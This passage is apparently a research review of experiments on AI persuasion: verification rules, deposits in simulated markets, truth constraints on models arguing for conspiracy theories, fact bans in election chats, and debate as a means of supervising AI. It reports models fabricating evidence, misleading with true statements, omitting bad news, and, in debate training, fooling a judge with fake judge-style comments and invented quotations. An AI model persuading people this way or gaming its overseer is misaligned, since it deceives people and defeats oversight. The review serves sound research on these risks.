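To test the effect of checking more directly, the researchers had Grok persuade GPT-5 mini under two further sets of rules. In the cheap-talk version, the persuader could claim anything and the receiver could not check it. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every attribute the persuader chose to mention.

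Without checks (cheap talk), fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When disclosed claims were fully checked (disclosure), fabrication nearly disappeared, but Grok instead omitted information, revealing only favorable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure, followed by the ordinary game and then cheap talk. As checking weakened, the receiver also became more pessimistic and rejected more true claims.

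This is the most direct evidence that checking changes how a model tries to persuade, because the persuader and receiver stayed the same. It comes from only one pair of models, though, and the cheap-talk version made claims free as well as unchecked. Free claims encourage a persuader to make more of them, which may explain some of the extra fabrication. The gain in accuracy under disclosure is partly automatic, since the receiver was given the right answer for every attribute the persuader mentioned.

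The shift to omission is more informative. If GPT-5 mini had taken silence as a sign of bad news, as in the car example, omission would have gained Grok little. Grok may have predicted that GPT-5 mini would not make that inference. It may also have made fewer claims to avoid their cost, if they still had one in that version.

### Teaching a receiver what to check

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve the receiver instead of the rules. For each game, they found the receiver that had scored highest against the same message. They calculated how often these receivers checked each kind of claim and how much of their budget they used. They gave Grok these figures as guidance, with a cap on budget use 25% above the best receivers' average, and had it judge the original messages again.

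Grok's average score rose by 0.8% in the smaller games and 6.5% in the larger ones, where its spending on checks fell by 18.7%. Its average shortfall from the best receiver, measured against whichever of the five persuaders made it largest, shrank by 5.1% in the smaller games and 23.6% in the larger ones. Grok mainly saved money without losing accuracy, though Mahmud and colleagues describe the result as greater robustness to persuasion. The persuaders also had no chance to adapt. If they knew which attributes a receiver usually checked, they could lie about the others.

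### Checks need consequences and careful receivers

A penalty for exposed lies made a large difference in a simulated market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents sold products that they could falsely list as high quality. Buyers learned the true quality after each purchase. In one market, they could only rate the seller. In another, sellers could also back a listing with a deposit, which was $8 for a high-quality claim. If the claim was false, a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and win the deposit.

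An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4. Passing off a low-quality product as high quality earned $6, or lost $2 if the seller had posted a deposit and the buyer challenged the claim. If the buyer challenged with probability $p$, a seller who had posted a deposit could expect 6 − 8$p$ dollars from cheating, which is less than $4 once $p$ exceeds one quarter. Buyers therefore don't need to challenge every false claim to make cheating less profitable than honesty.

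Counterfeit sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of all sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Each market had only five runs, and counterfeit sales varied widely between them. In separate runs where sellers faced a price war and could write to each other, deposits made little difference (8.0 counterfeit sales against 9.8). Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which deposits reduced cheating when the sellers were models and the buyers were people.

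An experiment on a market for expert services gives evidence against the view. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play experts who diagnosed a customer's problem as big or small and then chose the treatment. A big treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a small one cost 2 and solved only small problems. In one version, customers could verify which treatment they had received, but not whether it was the one they needed.

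In theory, that is enough to keep experts honest. At prices of 7 and 3, an expert earns 1 from either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At prices of 7 and 4, it would earn more from the small treatment, so a careful customer would expect to get it whatever the problem. Experts who want customers should therefore set equal margins, and the market's total income should double from 12 to 24.

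In the simulations, verification did no better than having no rules. The customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the margins implied about the expert's incentives. When the researchers made experts liable for solving the problem, the market worked in single-round games, the only ones in which they tested that rule. Erlei and Meub found that verification also helped less reliably than in earlier experiments with people. A rule that depends on the receiver drawing the right inference may therefore protect a model less than a rule that removes the worst option.

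### When the receiver can't check

A receiver that cannot check a claim can be too trusting or too suspicious. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that an unverified factual claim sways some models that review requests, while arguments and emotional appeals without new facts barely sway them. GPT-6.1 Sol was not swayed at all.

Suspicion can also do harm. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one player knows which room is deadly. In the 79 runs in which that player was honest, recent models often doubted its warnings, including Claude Opus 5 (84%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (65%). Players that expressed doubt entered the deadly room 44% of the time, and the others did so 21% of the time. The doubt may not have caused all of the difference, but an honest player with no proof clearly had trouble being believed.

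### Structured claims compared with free text

A form with one box per attribute could make checking easier, since the receiver can compare each value with a record and see which boxes are empty. MixTalk doesn't test this, because it varies whether the receiver can check claims, not the format of the message. No published experiment appears to randomly assign the same persuader to write free text or fill in a structured form.

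The nearest comparison is between free text and a two-valued message. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, had 13 models play a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who must decide whether to buy at a fixed price. Each game had 20 rounds. Some buyers stayed for the whole game and saw its full history. Others bought only once and saw summary figures, including how often earlier buyers had bought a bad product. The table gives the estimated effect of allowing free text, in percentage points:

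| Buyer | Does the seller know what a good product is worth to the buyer? | Good products sold | Bad products refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same buyer throughout | Yes | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| Same buyer throughout | No | −9.0 | −2.2 |
| New buyer each round | Yes | −19.0 | −22.0 |
| New buyer each round | No | −11.5 | −15.6 |

With free text, buyers missed more good products and, in most of these settings, clearly bought more bad ones, so their purchases depended less on quality. If half the products are good, the lost and added sales nearly cancel out, and total sales shift by only about −3 to +2 points. Free text therefore doesn't seem to have made the sellers much more persuasive overall.

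Shapira and colleagues suggest that where there is an objective truth, sellers can build trust by behaving consistently, and free text may only add noise. A bare recommendation is also easier to compare with what the buyer received than a paragraph of praise, which may contain nothing definite enough to be false. Format would then matter because it affects how easily buyers can check claims, as the fourth view holds. The experiment can't confirm this, because limiting messages to two values also removes all detail about the product.

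Price bargaining gives a more mixed result. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models exchange price offers and messages when only one side knew the other's limit. According to a model judge, the informed side rarely lied outright but often misled the other side or withheld information, and the uninformed side was somewhat too trusting. Yet the uninformed side got the better deal, mainly because it made tougher opening offers.

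The researchers then removed the messages between GPT-5.2 agents and left only the offers. The uninformed buyer's lead over the seller fell by about half, from 17.8% to 9.5% of the total gain from the deal. When the seller was the uninformed side, its lead barely changed (7.3% with messages and 5.6% without). These results may not carry over to a form for claims, because an offer commits the agent to a price, while a structured claim only asserts a fact.

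## Whether rules on content weaken persuasion or redirect it

When the insurer's agent could check every disclosed claim, the persuader stopped fabricating and began leaving out bad news. A rule on content might have a similar effect, because a persuader that cannot use one kind of material can switch to another. The best evidence comes from tests of two opposite rules, one allowing only true claims and the other allowing no facts.

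### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the first rule. The team includes all three researchers from the earlier conspiracy study, in which GPT-4 only argued against conspiracy theories. In the new study, the model also argued for them.

The four experiments had 3,996 participants in the US. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75, so that ratings had room to rise or fall. They then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for the theory or against it. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing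 for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

In the first two experiments, the instructions allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. The third withdrew that permission and added a truth constraint, which told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion. The table gives the average change in belief, in points:

| Model and instructions | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
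|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, may invent evidence | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, may invent evidence | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

These are changes from before the conversation to after it. There was no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to the AI about something else.

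Without the constraint, GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for false theories as when arguing against them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, and the model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Participants also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than its arguments against it. One participant who suspected that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior went from 49% to 99% confidence after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence.

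A second model then corrected the false claims. One participant's confidence dropped to 10%, and in the experiment with standard GPT-4o, average belief ended slightly below its starting level. People could evidently use accurate information when they got it, but few seem to have spotted the false information on their own.

With the truth constraint, the effect of arguing for a theory fell by about 62%, while the effect of arguing against one hardly changed.

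### Why the effect fell

Part of the drop came from poor compliance. Under the constraint, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model had often begun to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, about as much as when the model was instructed to argue against it.

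The average of 4.6 points therefore mixes two very different groups. If $x$ is the average change where the model did argue for the theory, then

$$0.852\,x + 0.148 \times (-14.4) = 4.55, \qquad x \approx 7.8$$

This fits the researchers' finding that the model kept 64% of its effect when it complied. Had it complied every time, the effect would have fallen from 11.9 to about 7.8 points, a loss of 4.1. The other 3.3 points were lost in conversations where it did not argue its side. Reversing the order of the calculation gives 3.5 and 3.9 points, so each cause accounts for roughly half of the drop. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance, which seems to understate how much weaker the model's arguments were when it did comply.

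Someone determined to get around the rule might find a model that follows orders more reliably. The only remaining loss in persuasion would then be the part caused by weaker arguments.

The 64% figure also has a selection problem. The model may have abandoned the theories with the least true evidence behind them, leaving the easier cases in the group that complied. To reduce this, the researchers tested how the model would have responded in each conversation if told to argue the opposite side. In conversations where it would have complied either way, arguing for the theory was still 3.1 points less effective than arguing against it, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1.

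### Misleading people with true statements

The model did become more accurate. The researchers had another model with web access rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted those below 40 as false:

| Instructions | Accuracy when arguing for | Accuracy when arguing against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 67.5 | 87.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
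| Truth constraint | 85.6 | 89.9 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The figures are for standard GPT-4o. They show that arguments against the theories contained few false claims even without the constraint, which helps explain why it had so little effect on them. The constraint also seems to have worked differently from a word limit. GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation with or without it, and made nearly as many relevant, checkable claims (12.0 with it and 12.6 without). These averages combine both sides of the argument, so they could hide a larger drop on one side.

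The remaining effect is harder to prevent because a model can still mislead people with statements that are each true, which is called paltering. In the aircraft example, a model could say that the US Army sprayed a chemical tracer over St. Louis in the 1950s without telling residents what it was, that some states pay for planes to seed clouds, and that the trails behind aircraft can last for hours. It would only have to leave out that the trails are ice crystals and that none of these facts has anything to do with controlling behavior. Because the claims are all true, checking them one at a time would turn up no errors.

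*JANUS* (2026), a study of how models can distort a message while keeping to the facts, cites earlier research on techniques that a rule requiring true statements permits. Equivalent descriptions of the same fact can lead to different judgments, and the order of arguments and the precision of numbers can change how important something seems.

Costello and colleagues separately analyzed the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. In these conversations, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 5.1 points under the constraint, and by 11.5 points with standard GPT-4o without it. The latter is almost the same as the overall average of 11.9, so GPT-4o did not need many false claims to persuade people of a false theory.

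This makes the weaker effect under the constraint harder to explain. If accurate conversations could raise belief by 11.5 points when the model was free to lie, accuracy alone should not have weakened persuasion so much. Perhaps the most accurate conversations without the constraint were about theories with more true evidence to draw on, whereas the constraint required accuracy on every theory. The instruction to be accurate may also have made the model add caveats or concede points, which would weaken an argument even if its facts stayed the same. Comparing conversations by accuracy can't settle this, because the researchers did not assign accuracy at random within each experiment.

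It is also unclear how much the model paltered (misled people with true statements). Costello and colleagues infer paltering from the combination of mostly accurate claims and false conclusions. Counting misleading statements directly is difficult. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and model persuaders, and the people and models that coded the conversations agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category.

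The same study suggests that models seldom rely on paltering alone if they are free to lie. Model persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%. Across 3,563 conversations, they misled without lying in 51, or 1.4%. A model with a truth constraint may therefore argue in a way it would otherwise rarely use, and tests of unconstrained models would reveal little about how well that approach works.

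### A comparison across separate samples

The researchers did not randomly assign people to a model with or without the constraint. They recruited separate participants for the third experiment, whose average age was 48, compared with 59 in the second. They also did not preregister the third experiment, although it used the same preregistered design as the second except for the instructions.

A difference between the samples is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the new participants had been harder to persuade, arguing against the theories should also have become much less effective. Its effect fell by 1.9 points, while the effect of arguing for them fell by 7.4. Even if the difference between the samples explains all of the 1.9 points and affected both sides equally, 5.4 points of the larger drop remain unexplained. Age also did not reliably predict how much people's views changed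 across the four experiments.

A bigger problem is that the instructions changed in three ways at once. They dropped GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence, added a rule to be accurate and made accuracy a second goal. Dropping the permission might have produced some of the effect on its own, so the experiment shows the combined effect of the three changes but not how much came from the accuracy rule.

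The result also seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive about politics. The difference in subject may explain this. On a question such as the state pension age, a persuader can find plenty of facts for either side, so permission to lie adds little. A false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence to support it. If this is right, a truth constraint will have the most effect when the facts mostly support the other side, which is presumably when people would want it to.

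### Newer models and refusal

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four more advanced models, all with their standard safeguards. The instructions again permitted invented evidence. The results when the models were supposed to argue for the theory were:

| Model | Argued for the theory (%) | False claims (%) | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
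| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 40.7 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 82.1 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 88.6 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 3.6 | −14.0 |

Although instructed to persuade people of the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of these conversations and openly declined in another 15.6%. People came away believing the theory less, so GPT-5.2's training seems to have had a stronger effect than the truth constraint had on GPT-4o. The instruction had the opposite of its intended effect, which goes beyond weakening or redirecting persuasion. This result also depended on the developer, because the other three models mostly followed the instruction.

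Of those three models, Claude had the lowest share of false claims, about half that of Grok or Gemini, yet it raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that Claude would have been just as persuasive if it had made only true claims. But it suggests that the share of false claims is a poor guide to how dangerous a persuader is.

Participants in the experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After a conversation against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations in favor of the theory had much less effect. The largest increase in willingness to post in its favor was 8.8 points, with Claude, and even that could be due to chance. These were stated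 intentions about hypothetical posts, but they suggest that an unconstrained persuader may change what people believe more than what they share.

### Banning facts in conversations with voters

A model can also be forbidden to use factual claims, which seem to matter most in the experiments on claim density. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this rule before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants in the same sample to a model under this rule or one with ordinary instructions, a comparison that was not made for the truth constraint.

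Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 for one to 100 for the other. They then had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers used GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models in Canada, and GPT and DeepSeek in Poland. The effect is the difference in ratings afterwards between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other. It combines two shifts of about 5 points each in opposite directions, so it cannot be compared directly with an effect measured against a control group.

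| Election | Effect with ordinary instructions (points) | Effect with facts banned (points) | Share of effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.0 | 4.2 | 59% |
| Poland | 9.9 | 2.2 | 78% |

The 95% interval for the loss runs from 2.5 to 9.3 points in Canada and from 3.7 to 11.8 in Poland, so there is clearly a loss, though its size is uncertain. The loss also appeared in stated votes. The share of Canadians who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation in his favor, and by 2.5 after one without facts.

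In Poland, the model arguing for Karol Nawrocki without facts had no detectable effect overall. Among people who already preferred Nawrocki, it moved the average 3.3 points toward the other candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski. Weak praise may have raised doubts about Nawrocki, but people who start near one end of a scale also have more room to move away from that end than toward it.

In the journal's peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers report that the models turned instead to storytelling, rapport, positive associations and enthusiasm. In one Canadian conversation, the model compared the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, to a ship's captain in rough water and then to a skilled gardener looking after the economy. It was still arguing for its candidate, but it gave the voter almost no reasons to support him. This rule therefore redirected the models to methods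 that worked much less well.

Besides facts, the instructions for the "no-facts condition" forbade rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking and any strategy based on reasons. One referee called them "extremely lobotomizing" and questioned whether they really amounted to an absence of facts. The models also largely stopped anticipating objections and asking people to think through the issue. The drop in persuasion could therefore come from the missing facts, the missing reasoning or both.

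The models also still made some factual claims under the ban. In Canada, where the two groups were almost equal in size, they made 1,497 checkable statements under the ban and 2,978 under ordinary instructions. Average accuracy under the ban was 4.7 points lower in Canada and about the same in Poland. A model that avoids specifics may therefore make fewer false claims, but because it makes fewer claims overall, not because its claims are more accurate.

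The election experiments adapted their instructions from the earlier conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues, where the ban reduced the model's effect by a similar proportion, about 65%. The ban therefore removed more than half of the effect in all three experiments, which covered different countries and subjects.

### A ban that cost much less

Lin and colleagues also forbade the model to adapt its arguments to the individual in Poland. It still acknowledged what the person had written, but then returned to general reasons for supporting the candidate. It personalized less, as instructed, and also used less storytelling, rapport-building and empathetic listening.

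Banning personalization reduced the effect from 9.9 to 8.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The interval includes a loss of up to 6.0 points, so the experiment doesn't prove that personalization is useless. But the estimated loss is only about a fifth of the loss from banning facts, and it is consistent with the small benefit of tailoring in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. A model that can't personalize its arguments can still use evidence, for which it seems to have no substitute nearly as good.

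These results also show why telling a model to use facts is different from requiring its claims to be true. In a related experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, the models were told to be "fact-based." The effect on 2,306 participants was only 2.9 points, and claims supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than claims supporting Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the models produced distortions despite instructions to remain factual. But the prompt never explicitly required each claim to be accurate. During peer review, Lin and colleagues changed their description of the instruction from "accurate" to "fact-based," the more precise term.

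### Separating lost persuasion from redirected persuasion

Of the rules tested, the ban on facts and reasoning has the strongest evidence that it weakened persuasion, because participants were randomly assigned and the models' substitutes made up for little of the loss. The ban on personalization mostly changed how the models persuaded. The truth constraint probably both weakened and redirected persuasion when the model argued for a false theory. It removed invented evidence and sometimes made the model change sides, but the model still had a smaller effect, based mainly on true statements. When the model argued against a false theory, the constraint made little difference to how it argued or how much it persuaded.

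A better experiment would randomly assign people from one sample to the same model under different rules. One group would get a model allowed to invent evidence, another a model with no instruction about truth, and a third a model limited to accurate claims. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the permission, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the truth rule. A fourth group could get a model that must also include any context needed to avoid a false impression. If that model were less persuasive for false positions than the third group's, the difference would directly estimate how much paltering contributes.

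The ban on facts should be split in a similar way. One model could use facts but not explain what follows from them, another could reason from things the person already accepts without adding new facts, and a third could do neither. The researchers would have to hold the number of words constant in every group and, wherever the rule allows facts, the number of claims. They would also need to test both true and false positions, since a rule that weakens both equally doesn't favor the truth.

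The main analysis should include every conversation, whether or not the model complied, to measure the effect a rule would have in use. A second set of conversations, with a model that reliably argues its assigned side, would show how much persuasion remains without refusals.

Such an experiment is feasible. The published intervals imply that individual changes in belief vary with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of roughly 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups, each group needs about

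$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 20^2}{4^2} = 400$$

people if the difference is 4 points, which is about what GPT-4o lost under the truth constraint where it complied. Four groups arguing for false positions would need 1,600 people, fewer than half as many as Costello and colleagues recruited. Detecting a 2-point difference would take four times as many, so a small contribution from paltering would be much harder to measure than the effect of the rule as a whole.

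## Whether word limits and debate rules help the truth

A truth constraint protects the receiver only if the persuader follows it. Debate relies on an opponent instead. Two persuaders argue for different answers before a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In practice, that may depend on the rules, such as how many words each side gets and what evidence it can show.

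### The cost of refuting a false claim

A word limit is meant to curb padding and rhetoric, which most help the side with the weaker evidence if the judge favors longer or more emphatic speeches. A short debate is also easier to check. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for a question that a circuit of $s$ elementary steps could settle, the judge has to inspect at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The debaters may still have to write far more than the judge reads.

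The argument against a word limit is that refuting a false claim often takes more words than making it. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) similarly reports that disproving a subtly wrong solution can be harder for language models than producing a solution.

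Short refutations can still work. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes two studies in which refutations of up to 140 characters did more to undo equally short false claims than simple retractions did. But a debater may have to answer many claims at once.

Suppose two debaters have 100 words each and disagree about whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the false side gives five reasons why they can't, at 20 words each. The true side spends 20 words stating its own case, and each refutation takes 40 words, so it can answer only two of the five reasons. If $L$ is the limit, $a$ the length of a false claim, $r$ the length of a refutation and $c$ the number of words the true side needs for its own case, then

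$$\text{share of false claims answered} = \frac{(L-c)/r}{L/a} = \frac{a}{r}\left(1-\frac{c}{L}\right)$$

With 100 words a side, the true side answers 2 of its opponent's 5 claims, or 40%. With 300 words, it answers 7 of 15, or 47%, but the number left unanswered rises from 3 to 8. A higher limit therefore helps the true side if the judge stops trusting a speaker after several refuted claims, but hurts it if the judge counts unanswered claims.

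The example assumes that each claim needs its own answer. One documented tumor in a shark would refute all five reasons at once, and 100 words would be plenty. Subtle errors are harder to refute. If the judge needs at least 120 words of explanation to be convinced, a 100-word limit allows the false claim but not its refutation.

### Experiments that varied the word limit

Early debate experiments used a word limit mainly as a precaution. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument and 900 in total. With GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters, human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. For model judges,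 the figures were 76% and 48%.

The researchers imposed the limit because a GPT-4 Turbo judge favored longer arguments, even when they were weaker. When debaters aiming for 100, 200 or 300 words competed against each other, those who wrote more won more often. This shows that writing more than an opponent helps a debater, but not that a low limit helps the truth, because neither debater has that advantage when both write 300 words.

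Agarwal and Khanna gave both sides the same word limit and varied it from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30. They used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each side made one statement with no chance to reply, and the same model played both persuaders and the judge. Most of the models made the fewest confident errors at limits of 90 to 120 words. Above that, the rate of confident errors rose again for Mistral 7B, stayed fairly low for Phi-4, and was higher again at 300 words for the Llama and Granite models. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers omit details the judge needs, while very long ones leave more room for rhetoric.

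Their experiment does not isolate length, however. The false side had instructions to be forceful and emotional, while the true side had to explain its answer neutrally. A higher limit therefore gave the false side more room for rhetoric and the true side more room for explanation. The true side also had to be concise, so it may have used less of a 300-word allowance, which would have made the false side's statements longer as well as more forceful. A fairer test would have both sides write neutrally in some debates and forcefully in others, at every length. The outcome measure is also weighted by confidence, so it can fall when the judge makes just as many errors but reports less confidence in them.

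*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of unequal length. In a group of models, the researchers lengthened only the misleading member's explanation, from one sentence to three paragraphs. On most tasks, accuracy fell as the explanation grew. This result suggests that giving both sides the same limit may matter more than how low the limit is, although the experiment was not a two-sided debate and the longer explanations probably contained more reasons.

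A judge can also get help with long arguments. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank the arguments in online debates and compared the results with a formal ranking based on how the arguments supported or attacked each other. With plain instructions, the models did best on short arguments, but worked examples and step-by-step reasoning largely removed this gap between short and long arguments.

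### Word limits when debaters learn from winning

A limit may matter more if training rewards debaters for winning, because they can then learn what sways the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of favorable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which attacked the solution and was rewarded with the share of unfavorable votes. The researchers capped the critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words in separate runs and left the solutions uncapped.

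Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The three word limits gave similar results, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated.

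In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for length, and think that debate training will usually teach models to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The critic's prompt included instructions to be honest and confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training the critic rarely conceded, because conceding lost it votes.

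These results support a word limit for the critic, but they don't show which limit is best, because the researchers did only one main run at each length. They also weaken the argument about how much it takes to refute a claim, at least in mathematics. Fifty words were enough to keep the solver's accuracy up, probably because a critic can point to one faulty step and let the judge check it. The researchers still consider the limit a compromise, since it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. This problem could be worse on questions without a checkable answer, which they did not test.

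*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical style shifted human judges' verdicts, but it did not establish that verbosity alone had an effect.

### Verified quotations

Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. They told the judge to trust only verified quotations. When they varied what debaters could write, a GPT-4 Turbo judge was least accurate with arguments alone, more accurate with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to quotations therefore helped the false side more than the true side.

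This fits the view that persuasion depends on whether the receiver can check claims. However, the quotation-only rule also removed the debaters' rhetoric and explanations, so better checking may not account for the whole gain. The task also favored quotations, because a passage from the story often bears directly on the answer. On a scientific question, a debater may need to explain why a result matters, which a quotation can't do. The tool caught invented passages but could not detect real ones quoted out of context.

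Debaters invent quotations when nothing stops them. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, and routinely invented quotations from the solver. A program could easily have caught these using only the text of the solution.

### Whether an opponent helps the judge

Other studies kept the word limit and the rules of evidence fixed and compared debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiments with one adviser, human judges reached 78% accuracy and model judges 54%, both well below their accuracy with debate. The debaters could read a text that the judges could not. Later studies without this advantage have had more mixed results.

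In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half skeptical, to judge specific claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued from reference sources over three rounds, either as two opposed debaters or as a single adviser. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser.

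The debaters and the adviser had the same kind of sources, so the experiment can't show whether the sources helped, but they were not enough to protect people from a lone persuader. People who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Having an opponent in the debate seems to have prevented many such errors. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

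Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. One copy argued for a true statement about a little-known development in science or technology, and another argued for a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers chose this limit to keep people's attention and did not vary it. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. The study had 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic.

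Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement with debate is smaller than it looks, because guessing would give 50% accuracy on average. The debate group started at 41.3%, so it would have gained 8.7 points on average by guessing the second time, and it finished 7.6 points above chance. The 507 participants were also split across five conditions, with about 100 in each.

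The model judges started from a very different position:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | Accuracy after debate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | −6.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models already had the right answer before the debate, so debating could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up no more accurate than a coin toss.

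To make the models more like the human judges, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a general belief about each topic, which was false half the time. Starting accuracy fell to between 50% and 54% for the five larger models. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three hardly changed. Both finished above the human judges' 57.6%, so the study's title overstates the difference between people and models. It is also unclear what a change of verdict means, because the models were told to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they may differ in which part they follow.

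Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. That would explain the larger gains in the story experiments, where the judge could not know the answer in advance. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If so, no word limit can make debate helpful when neither debater knows more than the judge.

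### More rounds

Allowing more replies gives the true side more chances to refute false claims, but also gives the false side more chances to make them. In Khan and colleagues' tests of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. With more rounds, GPT-4 Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5 Turbo became clearly less accurate.

More discussion can make a judge abandon a correct verdict that both debaters support. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined programming problems on which the judge was right after the opening statements but wrong after the full debate. The judge tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors. The researchers picked these cases because the verdict had changed, so the cases show how extra rounds can do harm but not how often they do.

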